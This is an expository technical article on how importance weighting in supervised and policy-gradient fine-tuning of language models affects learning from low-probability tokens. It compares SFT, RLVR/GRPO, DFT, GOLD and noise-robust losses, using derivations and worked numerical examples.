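# How importance weighting in policy-gradient fine-tuning affects learning from atypical examples

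## Fine-tuning, policy gradients and the importance ratio

In language-model fine-tuning, importance weighting means scaling the effect of a training output according to how probable that output is under the model being trained. Fine-tuning is the stage in which developers further train a model for a particular use after it has learned from a large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model demonstrations, which are prompts with finished answers, and raise the probability of every answer with the same weight. Policy-gradient methods, a branch of reinforcement learning, instead let the model produce answers, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well. In these methods, the model's probabilities affect how much an answer counts, either through an explicit ratio or because improbable answers are rarely sampled.

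The difference matters most for atypical examples, which are training outputs that the model gives low probability. Such an output may be a mistake that the model shouldn't learn, or it may demonstrate knowledge or a skill that the model lacks.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

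Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, calls the model being trained the policy. In the accompanying course slides, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers have tiny probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.00004, so it matters whether "low probability" refers to a token or to a whole answer.

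SFT starts from a demonstration $y^*$ that a person or another model wrote. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the loss in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token in the demonstration, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make this sum smaller. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Every term has a coefficient of one, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the token is right.

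### Reward, advantage and one training step

A policy-gradient method needs no demonstration. The policy samples an answer, a scoring procedure turns the answer into a number, the reward, and the update follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the answer did than a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate, and Lambert shows that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled token.

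SFT uses the same $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, with a demonstration in place of the sample and 1 in place of the advantage. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) uses this similarity to rewrite SFT as a policy gradient. SFT's outputs come from demonstrations, whereas the subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ in the policy gradient means that the average is over answers sampled from the current policy. An answer with probability one in a thousand therefore appears about once in a thousand samples, however good it is.

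Training is on-policy when the current policy samples the outputs it trains on, and off-policy when they come from another source, called the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy can be a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. SFT on human demonstrations is therefore off-policy.

For tasks with checkable answers, the most relevant setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR replaces the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR.

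Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one maths problem. A program compares each final result with a reference answer and finds two of the eight correct. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the group average is 0.25. The correct answers therefore have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before GRPO rescales them by the spread of rewards in the group. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including phrases that had nothing to do with the result. The optimiser makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

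RLVR uses the reference answer only to grade the model's samples. A wrong reference answer can therefore reward an error only if the policy produces a matching answer, whereas SFT trains the model directly on a wrong demonstration.

### Importance sampling

Practitioners commonly take between one and four gradient steps on the same batch of answers, according to Lambert. After the first step the policy has moved, and the batch is a sample from a slightly different model. Importance sampling corrects for this. It estimates an average under one distribution, $p$, from samples of another, $q$:

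$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} f(y)\right]$$

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives a one-line derivation that multiplies and divides by $q$ inside the average. The fraction $p/q$ is the importance ratio. In fine-tuning, $p$ is the current policy and $q$ the behaviour policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and we want to estimate the average reward under the current policy using samples from the behaviour policy.

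| Answer | Reward | Behaviour policy $q$ | Current policy $p$ | Ratio $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |

The true average reward under the current policy is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A plain average over samples from the behaviour policy would be near 0.30, which is too low. If each sample is weighted by its ratio and a hundred samples fall exactly as expected (70 A, 29 B, 1 C), the weighted rewards sum to 30 from the B answers and 20 from the single C. Dividing the total by a hundred gives the true average of 0.50.

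But one sample in a hundred supplies two fifths of this estimate. About 37% of batches of a hundred contain no C, and the estimate is then around 0.30. With two Cs it is around 0.70. A batch of ten with one C and three Bs gives 2.3, which is impossible as an average of rewards of 0 and 1. The estimator is correct on average over many batches but can be far off in any one, which is why Kimura and Hino describe plain importance weighting as unbiased but numerically unstable when samples are few. Lambert notes that in language-model training one token with a large ratio can dominate an update, so algorithms such as GRPO clip the ratio.

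The ratio is used even when training is nominally on-policy. *Importance Sampling*, a documentation page from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's, because the two can differ through non-determinism alone.

The ratio is large for outputs that the current policy favours more than their source did, and small for atypical demonstrations. If we swap the two probability columns, a teacher gives answer C 20% of the time and the model in training gives it 1% of the time. The ratio is then 0.05, so a demonstration of C has a twentieth of the weight it would have in SFT, which may be good or bad depending on what C is.

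### Three kinds of atypical example

C might be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes corrupting data by replacing the answer to a competition maths problem with a random integer between 1 and 1000. If a demonstration's reasoning leads to 204 but its final answer is 417, it ends in a token to which the model correctly assigns a very low probability.

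C might be correct but rare. For example, a figfont puzzle shows a word drawn in large letters built out of keyboard characters, and the answer is the word. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the tokens in figfont training data a mean probability of about 0.01 before fine-tuning, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in maths data a mean probability of 0.81. The puzzle answers are correct, but the pretraining text contained nothing like them. Ordinary worked solutions contain milder cases. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* points to correct steps that the model would be unlikely to take by itself.

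Or C might be a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a picture that the model would label "ball" and the training data labels "truncated icosahedron". The model has the object right, and the demonstration asks for another name. (In a geometry course the same label would be new information, so the kind of example depends partly on what the training is for.)

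A token with probability 0.01 can be any of the three, so low probability alone does not distinguish them, and SFT treats them identically. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, arguing that an improbable reference token may carry valuable information or may be noise, and that SFT corrects the model most strongly in both cases.

In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini-3-Pro to sort the tokens of reference answers into core reasoning and interchangeable phrasing, then computed each token's probability under the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens were phrasing. This is decent evidence that much of the improbable material in such answers is phrasing, but weaker evidence about any single token. The statistical test shows only that the two distributions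 differ, and the sorting had no category for errors.

Diao and colleagues found a more mixed set of tokens. They looked at tokens with low probability where the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, was also low. At these positions, the model confidently predicts something other than the training token. The tokens there included specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and plain noise. They call probability "an insufficient statistic" and add entropy as a second signal. Entropy helps to separate cases where the model is unsure from cases where it confidently predicts a different token, but it can't show whether the prediction or the training token is right, so it doesn't separate the names from the noise.

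Earlier work on image classification also had difficulty telling atypical examples from errors. A popular way to find mislabelled images is to treat those with a high loss as suspect, but *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) reports that this fails for rare classes, whose correctly labelled images also have high losses. In reinforcement learning, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds that low-probability tokens include both irrelevant noise and useful tokens such as "wait", which can open another line of reasoning.

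A weighting rule based only on a token's probability treats a wrong answer, a new fact and an odd phrase alike whenever their probabilities are equal. If it reduces the wrong answer's effect on the model, it slows the learning of the new fact by the same factor. How well the rule works on a dataset therefore depends heavily on which kinds of improbable token are common in it and how much each kind matters for the task.

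### What each kind of study can establish

Derivations give a token's exact weight as a function of its probabilities under the current policy and the behaviour policy. Because they hold for any dataset that meets their assumptions, they cannot show how many of the improbable tokens in a real dataset are wrong.

Experiments on fixed demonstrations, such as those in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, keep the model and data the same and change only how the loss treats each token's probability. Any difference in results therefore comes from that change, which makes these experiments the cleanest tests of weighting. But they involve no sampling and no negative advantages, so applying their results to reinforcement learning relies on argument rather than direct evidence.

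Experimenters who deliberately corrupt data know which examples are wrong. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) built image datasets in which 20% of examples had shuffled labels, another 20% were atypical but correctly labeled, and the remaining 60% were typical. This design lets experimenters distinguish errors from rare cases, which they cannot do using probability. The weakness of deliberate corruption is that the errors can be unrealistic. A random integer is a cruder error than a plausible wrong answer, so *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mainly uses wrong answers generated by other models as its noise.

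Researchers can measure probabilities, ratios and gradients during reinforcement-learning runs to check whether the derived weights still hold under clipping and the other components of a real algorithm. The findings so far are mixed. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites work in which rare tokens sustain exploration and work in which their large gradients destabilise training. Such an association is weak evidence of cause without an intervention, such as masking the tokens in question.

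Comparisons of whole training methods come closest to the choice a developer faces, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Lambert's *Lecture 10* collects several. Reinforcement learning and SFT differ in importance weighting, but also in who wrote the outputs and whether bad outputs count against the model, so a difference in their results is not by itself evidence about importance weighting.

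## The weight each example receives

SFT gives every demonstration a weight of one, whereas a policy gradient weights each answer in proportion to how often the model produces it. Wu and colleagues compare the two by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples.

### SFT as a policy gradient

Take one prompt $x$ with one demonstrated answer $y^*$. SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. We can write this as a sum over every possible answer $y$, using an indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ that equals one for the demonstrated answer and zero for all others:

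$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over answers sampled from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

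This has the form of a policy gradient. The reward is one for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else, and each sample's reward is multiplied by a weight of one over its probability. If the demonstration has probability 0.001, the policy would produce it about once in a thousand samples, with a weight of 1,000, so it contributes an average weight of one per sample. At probability 0.5, it would appear in about half the samples with a weight of 2, giving the same average.

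Wu and colleagues regard the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ as the fault in SFT. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss by the probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big) \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The "stop-gradient" sign sg means that the optimiser treats the factor as a constant. Because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the update direction becomes

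$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

SFT therefore performs gradient ascent on the demonstration's log-probability, and DFT on the probability itself. On-policy sampling with an exact-match reward does the same as DFT on average, because the policy samples $y^*$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, each such sample contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, and the product is $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. However, the individual updates differ greatly in size and frequency. For a demonstration with probability 0.001, on-policy training would typically draw hundreds of samples with no reward before making one full-sized update, whereas DFT makes an update a thousandth of that size every time.

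Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be $-p \log p$, whose slope changes sign at $p = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Training would then lower the probability of every demonstrated token that was already below that level.

### The push on a token's logit

The word "uniform" can be confusing because it refers to different coefficients in SFT and DFT, neither of which is the size of the update. SFT is uniform because every log-probability in its loss has a coefficient of one. Wu and colleagues also call the reward in DFT uniform, which is true in the sense that every probability has a coefficient of one.

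The push on the logits is a better measure. Li and colleagues, in their analysis of token reweighting, write the direction in which SFT moves the logits as $e_y - \pi$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a one at the demonstrated token and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the vector of the model's token probabilities. If the demonstrated token has probability $p$, its logit gets an upward push of $1-p$, and every other token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. A weight $w$ multiplies the whole vector, so with $w = p$ the push on the demonstrated token is $p(1-p)$.

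| Model's probability $p$ | SFT push, $1-p$ | Share of SFT total | Probability-weighted push, $p(1-p)$ | Share of weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 62% | 0.0099 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 31% | 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 6% | 0.09 | 26% |

In a batch with one token of each kind, the rare token supplies 62% of the total push under SFT and under 3% with the probability weight. The weight reduces the push from the token at 0.9 by only a tenth. The weighted push is largest at $p = 0.5$, and it is the same at 0.01 as at 0.99, even though the model has far more to learn about the token at 0.01.

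Most tokens in a familiar domain are easy, so a more realistic batch might have 95 tokens with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.01. The five rare tokens then supply about a third of the push under SFT and about 0.6% with the probability weight. These shares are more informative than the absolute sizes because Wu and colleagues, like most developers, use an Adam-family optimiser, which largely cancels overall changes in gradient scale. The shares are still only a guide to how the parameters change, because pushes from different tokens can reinforce or oppose one another.

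The weight rises as the model learns the token, so the reduction is not permanent. Suppose only two tokens compete for a position and training repeats the same example in small steps applied directly to the logits. A token that starts at probability 0.01 then needs about 19 times as much training to reach 0.5 under the probability weight as under SFT, and one that starts at 0.001 needs about 128 times as much.

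Wu and colleagues note that their rule reverses focal loss, a widely used classification loss that multiplies each term by a power of $1-p$ to concentrate training on hard cases. They justify the reversal by arguing that overfitting and memorisation have replaced underfitting as the main problem for large models. This is an assumption about the model and the data that the derivation does not support, though it may hold for a model trained on yet more worked maths.

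Improbable tokens can dominate an SFT update, as the table shows, but they don't make the gradient explode at the logits. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes "gradient explosion" to the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, which grows without limit as a token becomes less likely. But that factor multiplies the gradient of the probability, which on the target's logit is $p(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$. The product is $1-p$, which never exceeds one. The logit gradient for a token with a probability of one in a million is only about 1% larger than for a token at 0.01.

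Gan and colleagues report volatile training when they remove their correction for improbable tokens. However, their training groups also include the model's own answers, some with negative advantages, so the experiment does not isolate SFT. Their correction weights tokens by their probability only below a threshold, and tokens above it keep a weight of one. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a token with probability 0.11 would get about eleven times the push of a token at 0.09. In the three-token batch, the rare token's share would fall to 1.6%, lower than under DFT, because the other two tokens keep their full push.

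### Four denominators

Researchers use the term "importance ratio" for fractions with different denominators. Suppose the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.02 in some context. The token's probability in that context is 0.20 for the demonstrator, 0.01 for the frozen starting model, and 0.019 for the policy from a few steps ago.

| Denominator | Its value for this token | Resulting weight |
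|---|---|---|
| True behaviour policy | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Constant one | 1 | 0.02 |
| Policy a few steps earlier | 0.019 | 1.05 |
| Frozen reference model | 0.01 | 2 |

These ratios give the same token weights that differ by a factor of a hundred, so importance weighting reduces the effect of atypical examples with some of the ratios but not others.

Importance sampling requires dividing the model's probability for a token by its probability under the true behaviour policy. The resulting weight measures how much the two probabilities differ, not how rare the token is. A token that the demonstrator and the model each write 2% of the time has a weight of one. The token in the table has a weight of 0.1 because the demonstrator is ten times as likely to write it as the model is.

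Nobody knows the probability that a person would have written a given word. Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient* when training customer-service chatbots on existing transcripts. Earlier researchers had trained a second network to estimate the missing probabilities, but an estimate close to zero makes the ratio very large and the gradient noisy. Zhou and colleagues observed that setting the whole ratio to one, with rewards for single utterances only, gives the ordinary SFT loss. Setting only the denominator to one leaves the current policy's probability as the weight.

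Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, assumed that each of their $N$ demonstrations had probability $1/N$ under the behaviour policy. This makes the denominator the same for every example, so they dropped it. Their method, GOLD, multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability and by an estimate of future reward. With its simplest reward, which treats all demonstrations as equally good, the token weight is the one Wu and colleagues proposed five years later. Wu and colleagues call the $1/N$ assumption restrictive, though their own treatment of the demonstrator also makes the denominator constant.

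GOLD has two safeguards that DFT lacks. Pang and He compute the weights from a copy of the model that they refresh only periodically, and they set a minimum weight, tuned between 0 and 0.2. A minimum of 0.1 gives a token with probability 0.01 ten times the weight it would get under DFT. With or without a minimum, if the denominator of the importance weight is constant, an atypical token never gets more weight than a typical one. Pang and He describe the method as concentrating on "easy" examples to improve precision.

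Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually divide by the probability that the policy gave a few steps earlier. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) describes one version, in which the policy that generates the samples is a copy of the model, refreshed every $k$ updates, with $k = 5000$ as an example. The paper compares this to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO simplifies and which also makes several updates between refreshes. At each refresh the two policies are identical, so every ratio is one, whether a token has a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. The ratio therefore has no effect on atypical outputs at that point, and they have little influence because the policy seldom samples them.

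The ratios move further apart as training proceeds. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a ratio of 2, whereas the ratio of a token that starts at 0.9 can't exceed 1.11, because its probability can't exceed 1.

A frozen reference model also gives ratios of one at the start if training begins from that model. Because the reference stays fixed, each ratio then reflects how much the token's probability has changed since training began. A rare token gains weight as the model learns it, and a token loses weight as its probability falls, so an atypical example can end up with more weight than it has in SFT. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) contrasts this choice with GOLD's, which replaces the reference policy's probability with a constant. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives the fullest argument for the frozen reference.

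### SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg start from demonstrations that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced and that someone has filtered, keeping the good ones. The filter acts as a reward $R$ of one for an answer that passes and zero for an answer that fails. Importance sampling expresses the average reward of the current policy in terms of samples from the reference:

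$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y)\right]$$

They then apply the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$ and is an equality only at $u = 1$. Taking $u$ to be the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is, up to constants, the average log-probability of the answers that passed the filter. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on reward. The bound equals the objective when the policy equals the reference, and it loosens as the policy moves away from the reference.

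The bound loosens unevenly. If a good answer becomes twice as likely as it was under the reference, its term in the true objective is 2 and its term in the bound is 1.69. If it becomes a twentieth as likely, the true term is 0.05 and the bound's term is about −2. The true term cannot fall below zero, so a policy that neglects one good answer loses only that answer's contribution to the reward. Under the SFT objective, the loss can be arbitrarily large, which is why SFT pushes hardest on the demonstrations that are least likely under the model.

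To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce an auxiliary distribution $q$, which they are free to choose. Applying the same inequality to $\pi_\theta / q$ instead gives a weighted version of SFT:

$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Setting $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes every weight one and gives ordinary SFT. As $q$ approaches the current policy, the bound approaches the true objective and its gradient becomes the off-policy policy gradient. This also increases variance, because a few answers can receive very large weights. Qin and Springenberg therefore keep $q$ from moving too far from the reference and limit extreme weights. When the demonstrations come from people or from an unavailable model, they first train a model to imitate the full dataset and use it as the reference,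 so the guarantee depends on how well that model imitates the data.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the probability weight corresponds to a particular choice of $q$ in the same framework. They also show that this choice gives a strictly tighter bound than SFT's whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations.

For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the only acceptable answers to two equally frequent prompts. The average reward is then 0.455. The SFT bound is one plus the average of the two log probabilities, which is −1.36. The bound for the probability weight is one plus the logarithm of the average probability, which is 0.21. The second bound is tighter because it is much closer to the average reward.

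A tighter bound on average reward is an advantage only if average reward is the right thing to maximise. Raising the probability of the easy answer from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to the average, and so does raising the probability of the hard one from 0.01 to 0.11. The first change adds about 0.05 to the SFT objective, while the second adds about 1.2. If the hard answer is the one thing the demonstrations were meant to teach, the looser SFT bound is useful because it gives more weight to improving that answer.

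Zhu and colleagues also warn that the probability weight concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data, because a demonstration that becomes more probable gains weight, which makes it more probable still. This feedback is real, and to limit it they add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They also argue that the bound loosens as the probabilities become more uneven, but that doesn't happen in the two-prompt case, where the remaining gap depends only on the average.

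### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivations so far weight whole answers, whereas DFT and GOLD weight single tokens. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. An answer half as long, at the same probability per token, is nearly 38,000 times more probable. A weight based on the whole answer therefore mostly measures length, and Wu and colleagues found such weights too small to train with.

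They also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. For the 200-token answer, it is 0.9. If one token's probability were 0.01, the mean would fall only to 0.88, so a single atypical token barely changes this weight. Weighting each token separately gives that token a weight of 0.01 and leaves its neighbours at 0.9.

The per-token rule is more practical, but it is no longer the exact policy gradient. Pang and He set out what the approximation leaves out. The correct off-policy weight at position $t$ is a product of ratios over every token so far:

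$$w_t = \prod_{t'=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}{\pi_b(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Pang and He found that training with the product was sensitive to its settings and slow to converge, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. The earlier ratios correct for the possibility that the model would not have written the text before position $t$. Without them, the estimate is biased, although Pang and He cite evidence that it works reasonably well when the two policies are close.

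Li and colleagues likewise note that the weight treats the next token as if the model had sampled it, but the preceding text is always the demonstrator's. The per-token rule therefore follows the gradient of the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, which is the number of next tokens the model would be expected to guess correctly if someone restored the demonstrator's text after every guess.

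Under the exact policy gradient with an exact-match reward, every token in the demonstration has the same weight, the probability of the whole answer. A rare token therefore has the same share of the update within that answer as it would under SFT. The drop from 62% to 3% in the earlier table occurs within an answer only because the rule weights tokens separately. Actual reinforcement learning behaves more like per-token weighting when many continuations earn the reward. If an answer can succeed equally well after a common word or a rare one, the policy samples the rare word less often and reinforces it correspondingly less.

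### Does the rewriting explain SFT's faults?

Wu and colleagues treat the demonstrator as a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on the one answer in the dataset. This produces the exact-match reward and the factor $1/\pi_\theta$. They call the resulting reward structure "ill-posed" and blame it for SFT's unstable training and poor generalisation.

The algebra is correct, but it cannot support that diagnosis by itself. Any gradient that sums over outputs can be rewritten as an average over the policy's samples by dividing each term by the policy's probability, so the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ would appear for a good training rule as well as a bad one. Such a factor usually adds noise because the estimate depends on whether a rare sample is drawn. SFT doesn't have this noise, because the demonstration is already in the batch and its weight is exactly one. Wu and colleagues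 describe the reinforcement-learning reading as only a "theoretical lens".

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own planning solutions, keeping only those that a validator had accepted. They prove that SFT on the current model's valid outputs has the same update direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of one for a valid output and zero otherwise. The ordinary SFT loss, with a coefficient of one, needs no correction here because sampling has already made improbable answers scarce. Whether SFT departs from a policy gradient therefore depends on where the answers came from. Adding a probability weight to self-generated answers would count their probability twice. If the model produces one correct answer 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, sampling favours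 the first by five to one, and a whole-answer probability weight would raise that to 25 to one.

The point mass also describes most demonstrators poorly, because they could have worded the same answer in several ways. Suppose they write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, both correct, and the model has learned exactly those proportions. The SFT update, averaged over the data, is then zero, but the probability-weighted update is not. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that weighted SFT fits a distribution proportional to the sampling probability times the weight. Here the products are 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B, so the target is 84% A. As the model approaches that target, the weights change and the target moves further towards A. A eventually gets nearly all the probability, though the only reason in the data to prefer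 it is that it is more common.

Shu and colleagues also work out which weights would make SFT match RLVR when RLVR penalises moving away from a fixed reference model. For answers sampled from that model, the weight depends only on the reward and a normalising constant for the prompt, so a rare correct answer gets the same weight as a common one. The probability weight therefore corresponds to one of several reinforcement learning objectives, one with no such penalty.

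The rewriting restates the SFT loss and does not explain why SFT sometimes generalises badly. It is useful because it shows which quantity DFT maximises instead of the log-probability.

### A small weight still points the same way

All the weights in this section are zero or positive when applied to demonstrations. Li and colleagues prove that such a weight cannot reverse the direct effect of a training token. The push on the logits is $w(e_y - \pi)$, so any positive $w$ pushes the demonstrated token's logit up and the other tokens' logits down. For the corrupted maths solution that ends in 417 instead of 204, a weight of 0.001 makes the push towards 417 a thousand times smaller but doesn't change its direction.

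The result concerns only each token's own contribution to the logits. Because tokens share parameters, an update for one can lower the probability of another, and Wu and colleagues found that some training tokens became less likely under DFT. These decreases are side effects and don't specifically target errors. Deliberately lowering the probability of 417 requires a negative coefficient, which a policy-gradient method supplies when the model itself produces 417 and the answer scores below the baseline.

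## What theory predicts for noise and for rare examples

A probability weight can't reverse the push from a wrong label, so any tolerance of wrong labels in DFT has to come from other examples. Suppose a dataset contains many similar inputs and most of their labels are right. The loss then determines how the model trades off the many right labels against the few wrong ones. The loss that DFT descends, $1-p$, gives a very different result from the log loss of SFT.

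### Why the loss 1 − p tolerates random errors

Researchers on classification worked out the mathematics years before anyone applied it to language models. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, studied the mean absolute error, which for a softmax classifier is $2(1-p)$, with $p$ the probability of the given label. They call a loss $L$ symmetric if its values over all $k$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the model $f$ predicts for the input $x$:

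$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x), i) = C$$

The loss $1-p$ passes this test because the probabilities sum to one, so the losses over all $k$ classes always sum to $k-1$. Log loss fails because its sum depends on the model's prediction. With two classes, the sum is 1.39 if the model splits its probability evenly and 4.6 if the split is 99 to 1.

Now let a fraction $\eta$ of the labels be wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other $k-1$ classes. If $R$ is the model's average loss on correct labels, its average loss on the noisy ones is

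$$R_\eta = (1-\eta)R + \frac{\eta}{k-1}(C-R) = \frac{\eta C}{k-1} + \left(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\right)R$$

Under the symmetry condition, the total loss over all the wrong labels is $C-R$. Noise therefore rescales $R$ and adds a constant. This doesn't change which model has the lowest loss as long as the factor multiplying $R$ is positive, which requires $\eta < (k-1)/k$. The loss can therefore tolerate any share of wrong labels below 50% with two classes, or below 90% with ten.

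When 30% of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong and the model gives the right answer probability $p$, the average log loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so the model that minimizes it reproduces the error rate of the data. If the loss is instead one minus the probability of the label, the average is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, where the model always gives the right answer.

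A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 still ranks it first, so this advantage is smaller than it seems. The two models agree if a developer always takes the most probable answer, but they differ if the developer samples, as is usual for long chains of reasoning. With a 0.7 chance of being right each time, ten independent choices are all right only about 3% of the time.

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) combines the two losses into one family, $(1-p^a)/a$, which approaches log loss as $a$ goes to zero and equals $1-p$ at $a=1$. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li and colleagues) uses the same family for language models. Relative to log loss, the family weights each example by $p^a$. In the two-way case, the odds on the right answer settle at $(7/3)^{1/(1-a)}$, so $a$ controls how strongly the loss favours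 the majority.

| Exponent $a$ | Final probability of the right answer, 30% wrong labels | Weight of a label with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 1 (the loss $1-p$) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The benefit in the middle column comes with the drawback in the last column. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in a hundred classes, using clean labels. Log loss reached 39.9% test accuracy after seven passes through the data, whereas mean absolute error peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 passes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so under mean absolute error every example starts with a weight of about 0.01, whether or not its label is correct.

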